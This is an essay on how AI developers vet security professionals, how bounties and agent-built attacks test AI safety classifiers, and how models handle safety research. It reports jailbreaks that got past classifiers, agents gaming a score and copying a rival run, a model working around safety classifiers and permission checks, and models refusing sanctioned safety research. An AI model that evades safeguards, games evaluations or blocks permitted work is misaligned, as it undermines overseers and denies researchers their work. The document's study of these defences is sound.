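An agent's surroundings can be faked, because whoever controls the machine controls most of what the agent sees on it. An attacker could fill a folder with plausible code, references to invented colleagues and a forged contract, and could have another agent write it all in an afternoon. This takes more effort than writing a sentence that claims permission, but the attacker can reuse the folder.

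Some facts are harder to fake because they come from outside the workspace. A company may publish an invitation to test its website, and public records may show who registered an address. The agent's developer could look these up from its own servers so that the user's machine can't alter the results. Such checks help with a live target but very little with a program built to evade a commercial product, because even a genuine workspace doesn't show where the program will end up.

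Checking a target can also be intrusive. Opening a website's front page and reading its certificate is what any browser does. Scanning the site for open services or trying a login goes further, and could be the opening stage of an attack. An agent that scans a hospital's network to find out whether it may attack the hospital has already done part of what it needed permission to do. The scan could also set off alarms and waste the security team's time.

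The user also has a claim to privacy. Few people would want an agent to search their email for signs of guilt because they had asked about a spam filter. A reasonable limit is for the agent to rely only on what it needs to read for the job and what it finds through ordinary visits to public pages. If it still can't tell who owns a live target, it should ask the user or leave the target alone.

### Hospitals that want to test themselves

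The framework's red list includes hospitals and power companies, so every agent would have to refuse to help them test their defences, whatever permission they could show. Both are frequent targets for criminals and have good reason to run these tests. Small hospitals that can't afford a red team would lose the most.

There is a serious case for the list. A misjudged test on a shop's website may cost a day's sales, while one on a hospital network could interrupt treatment. Agents have spent hours attacking the wrong organisations in exercises that professionals designed, so it is reasonable to doubt that they should touch live medical systems at all. Jones and colleagues also present the list as a starting point for security professionals and policymakers to refine.

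But the danger comes mostly from attacking systems that people are using, and a ban on whole sectors covers much more than that. A hospital could test whether its email filter catches malicious attachments by running a copy of the filter on a machine with no connection to patients or their records. An agent could confirm much of this setup from the workspace, and the framework's green class seems to allow the test unless someone reads the red list as a ban on anything involving a hospital. A test on the live network would require proof that the hospital had agreed, and nothing an agent finds on a user's machine can reliably provide that.

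## Verified access for security professionals

An AI agent can't easily confirm during a conversation that a hospital has authorised a security test. But before the conversation starts, the AI developer can check that the hospital exists, that the applicant works there and that its staff includes a professional security tester. If the developer attaches the results to the account, the agent doesn't have to infer these facts from a few messages and files.

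When OpenAI began its first programme of this kind in February 2026, it used a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" as its example of an ambiguous request. Account verification is much harder to fake than a claim of permission typed into such a request.

Vetting can confirm who a user is and what work they usually do, but not that a server's owner has agreed to a particular test. A vetted tester can also misread the scope of a test or hold a grudge against a former employer.

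### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's first programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Approved users still couldn't steal data, make or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. Read literally, the ban on making malware would have covered some of the evasion tools that red teams use.

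By May, OpenAI had three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for work such as authorised red-teaming and penetration testing. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber went first to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure and would still block them from tasks such as credential theft.

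The current names date from August, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from general-purpose models for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red added models OpenAI trains specifically for security, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

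OpenAI has since narrowed both tiers, which in August it offered to individuals as well as organisations. It now accepts only businesses for Red, although some individuals have access as an exception. Adults can still apply for Blue on their own, but it no longer loosens the safeguards on the newest general-purpose models.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
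| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets the same answers from GPT-6.2 Astra as someone with no approval at all.

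OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, after incidents that summer in which agents attacked systems outside their tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to stay within the scope researchers set, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) adds that it was trained to be more cautious about what the user intends. Training the model to stay in scope is a sensible addition to vetting users, because vetting doesn't prevent an agent from leaving that scope on its own.

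OpenAI checks applicants' identity and asks about their organisation, its security skills and their planned work. It also considers how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity in general, which leaves it a lot of discretion. Since 1 September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. Organisations with Red must use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). Programs that call GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from an approved network address.

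Every member must accept a policy against cyber abuse, which forbids using OpenAI's services to compromise information systems. Dual-use work counts as abuse when the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. This is closer to how the law treats hacking tools than a list of banned techniques would be, but OpenAI can rarely see whether a client has signed an authorisation.

### What the completion rates measure

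OpenAI built an internal test to show how much difference the tiers make. It measures how often each model responds to advanced requests involving tasks such as chaining several exploits, getting past login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber under Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
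| GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol added only half a percentage point because the model itself was declining almost all of these requests. Blue users who got past the filters were usually still refused. OpenAI responded in August by training a different model and putting it behind a stricter check. Verifying users without changing the model's training would have made very little difference to a professional red team.

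Blue can still be useful despite the 2.0% figure, because it is meant for jobs such as malware analysis and incident response, which the test doesn't cover. OpenAI also designed the test to measure the drop in refusals, so it may include a disproportionate share of requests that the standard model declines. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests the test contains.

These rates measure how often the models responded, not how often attacks succeeded. In OpenAI's other tests, the more willing model was not always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but Sol did better on a harder test under the standard turn limit. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

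A high completion rate is also weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that complied with every request would score 100%. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asked for a tool to bypass a computer's built-in protection for saved login data, without mentioning a client or a test. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three configurations refused. With no context in the request, the vetting of the account was the only basis for distinguishing a red team from a password thief.

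### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level. Anthropic said in July that approval could lift the blocks on high-risk dual-use work with Opus and Sonnet, including exploitation and offensive tools, but not those on ransomware development or mass data theft. A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave the more capable Mythos models to organisations that secure the most critical software.

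Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged the two. It also states that, by default, the safeguards on generally available models "block most cyber work". People without approval can still review code, patch known problems, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort security alerts. The tiers apply to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
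|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red-teaming, adversary emulation, offensive tool and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house or government red teams | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or flight systems |
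| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of the organisation's standing and the team's record | The same checks, plus authority to test such systems and a list of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication, new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
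| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer accept long-lived API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use the model.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. Anthropic asks an in-house team to prove that its organisation has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. The team must also name its lead, show certifications or past work, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for reporting a vulnerability.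 A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent client work.

Firms need further approval before they use the access for clients. Their own staff must run the model, and clients may receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic has since begun accepting applications for some defensive products too, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

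In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Few capable attackers will state such an intent. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that real-time blocks on deploying ransomware still apply to red teams.

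Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic tested its safeguards at each access level by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack exercises, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

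The four successes suggest that the separation between the lower tiers sometimes fails, although ten exercises are too few to say how often. The Red Team result matters more. Nothing stopped the model during such an exercise, so protection against a dishonest member depends on vetting beforehand and monitoring afterwards. The test also doesn't measure how often Defense Access still blocks the work it is supposed to allow, which most defenders would want to know.

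### Where evasion tools and product tests fall

Neither company lists evasion tools by name. Anthropic's closest categories are offensive tool development and adversary emulation, which means copying a known attacker's methods to see whether a client's defences would catch them. Emulating a group known for avoiding endpoint products has to include trying to avoid them. A request for a program that a named product won't detect therefore seems to belong in Red Team Access, though Anthropic could treat some techniques as severe enough for the tier above. The programme doesn't cover Fable models, so Anthropic's ban on using Fable 5 to bypass endpoint products still applies.

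Testing a newly bought scanner with known samples requires much less access. An ordinary account may be enough for an administrator, but analysing the malware may require Defense Access. OpenAI likewise puts malware analysis and detection engineering (writing and improving detection rules) in Blue.

The vendor's engineer doesn't fit neatly into either Defense Access or Red Team Access. Detection engineering falls under Defense Access, but making new malware that the company's own product misses looks like offensive tool development. Anthropic intends Red Team Access for firms and teams whose core work is offensive, and it lets approved organisations add only the people on the team named in the application. A large vendor can have its red team make the samples and give them to its detection engineers. A small vendor with three detection engineers may have nobody who qualifies for Red Team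 Access, even though it can fix the detection gap for every customer.

A freelance penetration tester can't apply for the higher tier at either company. Anthropic used to have a single access level, and approval could unlock offensive tools without any of the requirements that Red Team Access now has. Existing members keep those terms on the models they already use, but an individual who joins now gets only Defense Access.

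### Applying during a break-in

Two days is a long wait for an investigator with an intruder in the network, but some decisions come faster. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes being blocked in the middle of a Claude Code session and going through verification the same day. While Anthropic reviews applicants for the higher tiers, it also gives those who qualify Defense Access, which covers incident response.

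Approved users may not get access immediately. On most products an administrator has to switch it on for the right people. Customers who use Mythos models through an outside cloud provider wait about another five business days. In OpenAI's Codex app, the Daybreak setting is off by default, so an approved user can keep getting standard refusals without realising why. An organisation that expects to need this access should set it up and test it well before an attack.

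Many organisations don't expect to need verified access. Hugging Face, for example, joined OpenAI's programme only after its investigators had run into refusals. A list of approved defenders will always miss some of attackers' next targets, and organisations with no security staff to fill in the form will probably be missing most often.

Both companies are trying to recruit such defenders earlier. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. Anthropic (2026) has started a programme that sends engineers, models and threat research to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and another that scans open-source software for free. These programmes will help the organisations that hear about them, but the better remedy for everyone else is to stop blocking low-risk investigation. Anthropic still warns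 that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by anyone without approval.

### Identity documents and stored conversations

An individual applying to Anthropic for verified access needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that an outside company, Persona, carries out Anthropic's identity checks, and that Anthropic says it won't train models on the data. That promise doesn't remove the risk of a leak, which security researchers have more reason than most people to worry about.

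Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Conversations from a member's investigation could contain a client's source code or passwords that an intruder has stolen. Organisations that are already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption within the programme. Anthropic plans to let other eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but that option isn't generally available yet. OpenAI handles retention separately, and joining Daybreak doesn't bring an exemption.

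./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) objects to all of these conditions. The writer, a senior engineer, asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product they work on. Claude found a flaw that could be fixed with one line, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer was unwilling to wait several days, hand over a passport and accept data retention to get permission to protect the product.

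Much of this anger should be directed at the classifier. Anthropic says people need no approval to find and patch flaws in their own code, so the block was probably a mistake. The engineer also wanted to know whether published exploits would work against the company's services, which is closer to the work Defense Access covers. The case for retention is strongest for red teams, because Anthropic blocks very few of their requests. It is weaker for someone fixing their own software, who gets less freedom in return and could do less damage with it.

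### Freelancers, small firms and foreign organisations

The companies have a reason to close their higher tiers to individuals. Someone working alone has no employer to run background checks, control their laptop or dismiss them for going beyond a client's permission. A record of reporting vulnerabilities doesn't prove that someone is trustworthy either, since the extortionist also claimed bug bounties.

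The rule still excludes some competent people because they work alone. A freelancer with twenty years of experience can't meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers, while two recently certified colleagues with a year-old company and one client might. A separate route for individuals, with closer monitoring and a lower usage limit, would be fairer but would take more staff to run. For now, freelancers who need offensive tools have to join a firm that qualifies or use other models.

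Small organisations can hire a vetted firm instead of applying for access themselves. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may build OpenAI's models into their products and services. This suits a hospital that doesn't want to run its own tests, if it can afford to hire a firm. OpenAI says too many defenders still lack access to frontier models.

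Anthropic also considers where an applicant is located, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It reviews Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign grid operator that wants to test its own control systems may depend on US approval. These concerns are reasonable for powerful attack tools, but they are unrelated to whether the operator is honest.

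### Stolen accounts

Vetting makes some accounts far more attractive to steal, because a model with Red Team Access can carry out many of the attacks it would refuse to carry out for an ordinary account. Attackers already trade stolen access keys, and the identity behind a vetted account is genuine, so nothing about the account itself would look wrong.

Many of the security controls are there for this reason. Keys that expire within a week quickly lose their value, and Anthropic requires red teams that use its developer console to turn off API keys. The cap on users limits how many logins a criminal could steal. Exceeding the cap suspends access for the whole organisation, which is safe but could be very inconvenient during a test.

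An intruder on a tester's laptop could use a session the tester has opened. Hardware keys don't prevent this, because the tester's login was real. The developer's best chance is to notice that the account has started doing different work, perhaps attacking a country's ministries after months of testing banks. To notice that, the developer needs records of what the account normally does, which is the most persuasive argument for data retention at the higher tiers.

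### Leaving for open-weight models

The engineer used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on servers in the EU, instead of applying. The engineer says the model confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked that the fix worked. In the post, the engineer also complains that criminals don't have to ask anyone's permission.

Scale AI has measured part of the difference between open-weight and closed models. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the leading open-weight model gave prohibited help on 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1%. These figures don't measure how useful the open-weight model's answers were.

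Vetting means that mostly defenders benefit from the closed models' lead. As that lead shrinks, Bianco's complaint about the safety penalty also applies to passport checks, waiting for approval and stored conversations. A faster application process would have done little for the engineer, who wanted a one-line fix and had no reason to think it needed permission.

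## Requests to attack AI safety classifiers

An endpoint product runs on its customers' machines, so a new detection rule helps only the customers who receive it. A commercial AI safety classifier usually runs on the developer's own servers, where one repair protects every user at once. Finding and reporting a weakness is therefore more worthwhile. But a successful attack can do more harm, because the attacker gains whatever help the classifier blocked. For the most capable models, that may include help with biological weapons.

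### Four requests in similar words

A user who wants inputs that a safety classifier misses may be testing their own classifier, taking part in a developer's bug bounty, studying a published defence or trying to defeat a live commercial safeguard.

| Request | Permission | Harm if the user is lying | Who can repair the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the user's own classifier | From the user's company | Usually limited to services with the same or a similar classifier | The user's company |
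| Take part in a bug bounty | From the developer, on the programme's terms | Potentially severe, but lower if the work stays on a test system | The developer, who receives the report |
| Study a published defence | Rarely needed for a downloaded copy | Depends on whether anyone relies on the defence | Its creators, though copies already downloaded may stay weak |
| Defeat a live commercial safeguard | None | Potentially severe | The developer, if anyone reports the weakness |

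An agent can treat a user's own safety classifier much like any other content classifier and look for its code and training data in the workspace. But the user's company may have built its classifier on a public model such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. An attack on the company's copy could then work on other companies' copies too.

Researchers who publish a defence generally expect others to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. All were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Without the attacks that exposed these failures, people might still be relying on the defences.

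A bounty participant has permission only on the programme's terms. Anthropic's early bounty, for example, was invitation-only and let participants test an unreleased safeguard in a controlled environment. An agent can confine its work to that test system, where the developer can fix weaknesses before the public depends on the safeguard. If the user points the agent at the public service instead, the bounty may not cover the work. An agent can't rely on a user's claim to be in a bounty, since anyone can make that claim. In its tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

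An agent should decline to build an attack on a live commercial safeguard outside a bounty or similar agreement, because the developer hasn't consented and the user could keep or sell the attack. This rule will turn away some outsiders who would have reported what they found, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 in June 2026. However, researchers with an employer and a track record can usually ask the developer for permission first. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks found on public forums if the jailbreaks unlock help with biological threats across many questions, and people can report these without having an agent build a new attack.

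### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Anthropic set the pattern for large tests of this kind of safeguard with a bug bounty, and published the results in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safety classifiers trained on examples that an AI model generated from a constitution, here a written list of permitted and prohibited content. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Someone with no expertise would need a jailbreak that reliable to make a weapon, because the project has many steps.

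Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 people. About 183 actively participated over two months. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

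None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant had answers to more than six, even across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. One report initially looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers. An attacker could exploit that kind of mistake too, which is a good reason to test the whole system and not just a copy of the classifier.

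The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too cautious for any commercial service. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The bounty's participants never attacked it, but Anthropic tested it on computer-generated jailbreak attempts. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone.

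The version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the bounty's wider subject matter, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems, so it would be a mistake to quote them as one result.

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them found a universal jailbreak, and another found one that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

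The public test was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Still, if the test had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have reported no successes. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak is of little use unless it includes how long they looked and what they stood to gain.

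### Later bounties and a successful attack

In January 2026 Anthropic announced a second generation of the classifiers. Testers had found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

The rate is probably higher than that average for people whose work is close to the prohibited subject. Sharma and colleagues had already found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. A classifier that covers cyberattacks affects security professionals in the same way.

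In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) made the clean record on universal jailbreaks less reassuring. It reported that one attack got past the latest deployed biology classifier in 92% to 100% of tests on three Claude models. The attack reduced the models' capability by less than 5%, whereas other attacks that often got through had made the models' answers much worse. The tests used only 25 harmful prompts, and the success rate counts exchanges that the classifier failed to block, whether or not the answers were useful. Even so, the result is strong evidence that months of testing had missed an important weakness.

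SC Media reports that a public bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Amazon's report the same month showed that the safeguards could be broken, at least for routine defensive work.

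Bounties seem to be good evidence that a safeguard resists many attackers for a while, but poor evidence that nobody will defeat it. After a bounty ends, developers still depend on outsiders to find and report flaws the participants missed. Only the developer can repair a hosted classifier, and the repair can also reduce mistaken blocks. Anthropic, for example, retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

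### Agents that break published defences

Human testers did most of the work in the Constitutional Classifiers bounty, though some used AI models to help develop attacks. If agents can do more of this research, their refusals will matter more to people who build safeguards.

In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues measured how well agents could do similar work alone. The agents had to produce adversarial examples that got past published defences for image classifiers. Of the 75 defences in the benchmark, 51 came from real research code and 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it reduced a classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

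Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, defeating 11 of the 51 defences (21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the simplified versions, defeating 18 of 24 (75%). Attacking each defence cost about $0.50 to $4, depending on the model. These models are long out of date, and the benchmark doesn't include safeguards for language models.

A year later, researchers from Imperial College London, institutes in Tübingen and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested newer agents on such safeguards. In their paper, *Claudini* (2026), the agents tried to improve on more than thirty existing attack methods with little human involvement.

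| Target | Best existing method | Best agent-made method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's downloadable safety classifier | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in what it reads | 82% | 100% |

The figures are attack success rates. The classifier test used only 40 questions, but a separate run by another agent reached 75%, so the improvement was probably not luck. The agents mostly recombined existing ideas and performed much worse when they had only one earlier method to start from.

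The agents also needed supervision. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began gaming the score in ways that did not help on new questions. In another experiment, the researchers had to intervene after a Codex agent noticed a competing Claude run on the same machines and copied from its solutions.

These attacks need direct access to a model's parameters, so an attacker couldn't use them in the same way against a hosted commercial classifier. This limits the harm from such research, and the researchers published their attacks and code. They argue that every new defence should at least survive attacks developed by agents, because testing only against fixed attacks often makes defences look stronger than they are.

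That is a good argument for letting agents attack downloadable defences in a laboratory. Refusing would also achieve little, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The case is weaker if a company already uses the same classifier to protect a live service. The researchers should then warn the company before publishing a working attack, and an agent can reasonably suggest this.

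### Models that refuse safety research

The agents in *Claudini* evidently agreed to build the attacks, but some models have refused much milder safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The tasks included generating training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitors for live traffic. In some scenarios, the model would help change or replace itself.

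The researchers looked for sabotage and found none, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help, far more often than Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did. The purpose of the research had the most effect on whether a model refused. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 sometimes objected to research that would, for example, reduce a model's instinct for self-preservation or its willingness to report wrongdoing. They also objected to taking part in their own training and to changing live systems without human approval.

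Some of that caution was sensible. A model that offers recommendations but requires a person's approval before changing a live system has not really obstructed the research. A refusal based on the model's disagreement with the study's purpose is harder to defend, since safety researchers often need to change behaviour that a model would prefer to keep.

Models probably refuse ordinary safety research less often than they refused the tasks in these tests. The institute chose safety topics that had provoked unusual behaviour in earlier versions of the models. It also told the AI system running the scenarios to convince the model that the task was against its interests. When the researchers removed this pressure from more general research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly more, so the pressure doesn't explain all the refusals.

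The institute's staff also encountered two refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text that described the test scenarios, saying it did not want to assist research involving deception or harmful capabilities. In another project, a researcher wanted help editing transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, and the Opus 4.5 preview still refused. Both tasks were part of testing AI models for safety, and a more capable assistant would have recognised that.

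A small experiment suggests that stating the purpose of a request can make models more likely to refuse it. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports that some of the older Claude and Gemini models tested refused more often when the phrase was added to 100 harmless rewriting tasks, each run three times. Something similar happened to the student defenders who claimed authorisation, though neither study shows why.

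Newer Claude models appear to refuse safety research less often. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios and reports almost no refusals by Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos Preview. When asked, the models could tell these scenarios from real use, so they may behave differently outside the tests. Most of the scenarios also involved adjusting and monitoring models, and a model that helps with those tasks could still refuse to attack a safety classifier.

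### When the target belongs to the agent's own developer

In *Claudini*, Anthropic's agent learned to defeat a safeguard made by OpenAI, a competitor. The research was legitimate because OpenAI had released the safeguard for anyone to download. But if Claude were willing to attack OpenAI's safeguards and refused to attack Anthropic's, outsiders would find more of OpenAI's weaknesses, and Anthropic's products might look safer than they were. Each company would therefore have an incentive to train its models to refuse attacks only on its own safeguards.

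An agent has good reason to be careful when asked to attack its own developer's safety classifier, because it may be running behind that classifier and could use what it learns to evade it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Testing attacks on an isolated copy of the classifier would reduce this risk without stopping the research.

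A developer can also check permission more easily when the target is its own system. It knows who has joined its bounty programme and can loosen the safeguards on their accounts, as Anthropic already does for some vetted users. Anthropic can't check who has joined OpenAI's programme in the same way, so its agent has less reason to accept a claim of permission to attack OpenAI's live service. This is a reason to give more help to verified people who test the developer's own safeguards, and to be more cautious about attacks on a competitor's.

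A criminal who gets past OpenAI's classifier can do as much damage as one who gets past Anthropic's, if the models behind them are equally capable. An agent that protected only its own developer's safeguards would be serving that developer's interests more than the public's.

Developers already have a lot of control over who tests their safeguards and how the results are presented. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging a claim against its own product. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar US organisations did.

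A developer's commercial interests can also affect what its models will help with. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic is entitled to run sensitive cyber and biology filters, but criticises its additional safeguards on developing frontier language models. Such restrictions may reduce real risks, but they could also hinder competitors and independent researchers, and outsiders cannot easily tell which consideration mattered more.

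Anthropic has invited some scrutiny by paying people to attack its classifiers and publishing the results when they succeeded. But the developer sets the rules of a bounty and often chooses the participants. Independent researchers need agents that will help them even when the findings might embarrass the agent's developer.

An agent should apply the same rules to every company's safeguards. It should help with laboratory research on a downloadable classifier regardless of who made it, and decline an unauthorised attack on a competitor's live service as firmly as one on its own developer's. An outside body could check this by sending the agent pairs of requests that differ only in the name of the company targeted. The developer shouldn't choose that body.

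## Written rules, partial help and training

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave and separate rules for the people who use them. The rules for models and the rules for users treat security work differently, so a penetration tester can fully comply with a usage policy and still have the agent refuse the job.

### What the published rules allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to bypass "authentication systems, endpoint protection, or monitoring tools without authorization". It also forbids them to create malware, but it exempts security research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns, on systems whose owner has agreed, or within an authorised bug bounty. Anthropic (2025) added the section on attacking computers, effective 15 September 2025, in response to agents' growing abilities. The current wording took effect on 12 November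 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

Together these clauses seem to allow a red team to write an evasion tool for a client's test, but Fable 5's safeguards would still block the request. Anthropic accepts that this can happen, and tells customers that a block doesn't by itself mean they have violated the policy. The difference is reasonable because customers know whether the client agreed to the test, so a rule for them can depend on it, while the model usually doesn't know and needs a rule it can follow anyway.

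The exemption also depends on where the work takes place, which poorly predicts where a finished tool will end up. It arguably covered the Chinese-speaking operators who confirmed vulnerabilities in their own lab, until they turned to government organisations. ConductAtlas finds a similar division between authorised and prohibited security work in OpenAI's usage policies.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the rules for its models, includes a short list of red lines for every deployment. One is that nobody should use the models for the "creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that the red lines stayed the same. The red line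 on weapons leaves open whether a program that gets past one endpoint product is a cyber weapon. OpenAI presumably means something more destructive, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why it offers Daybreak Red.

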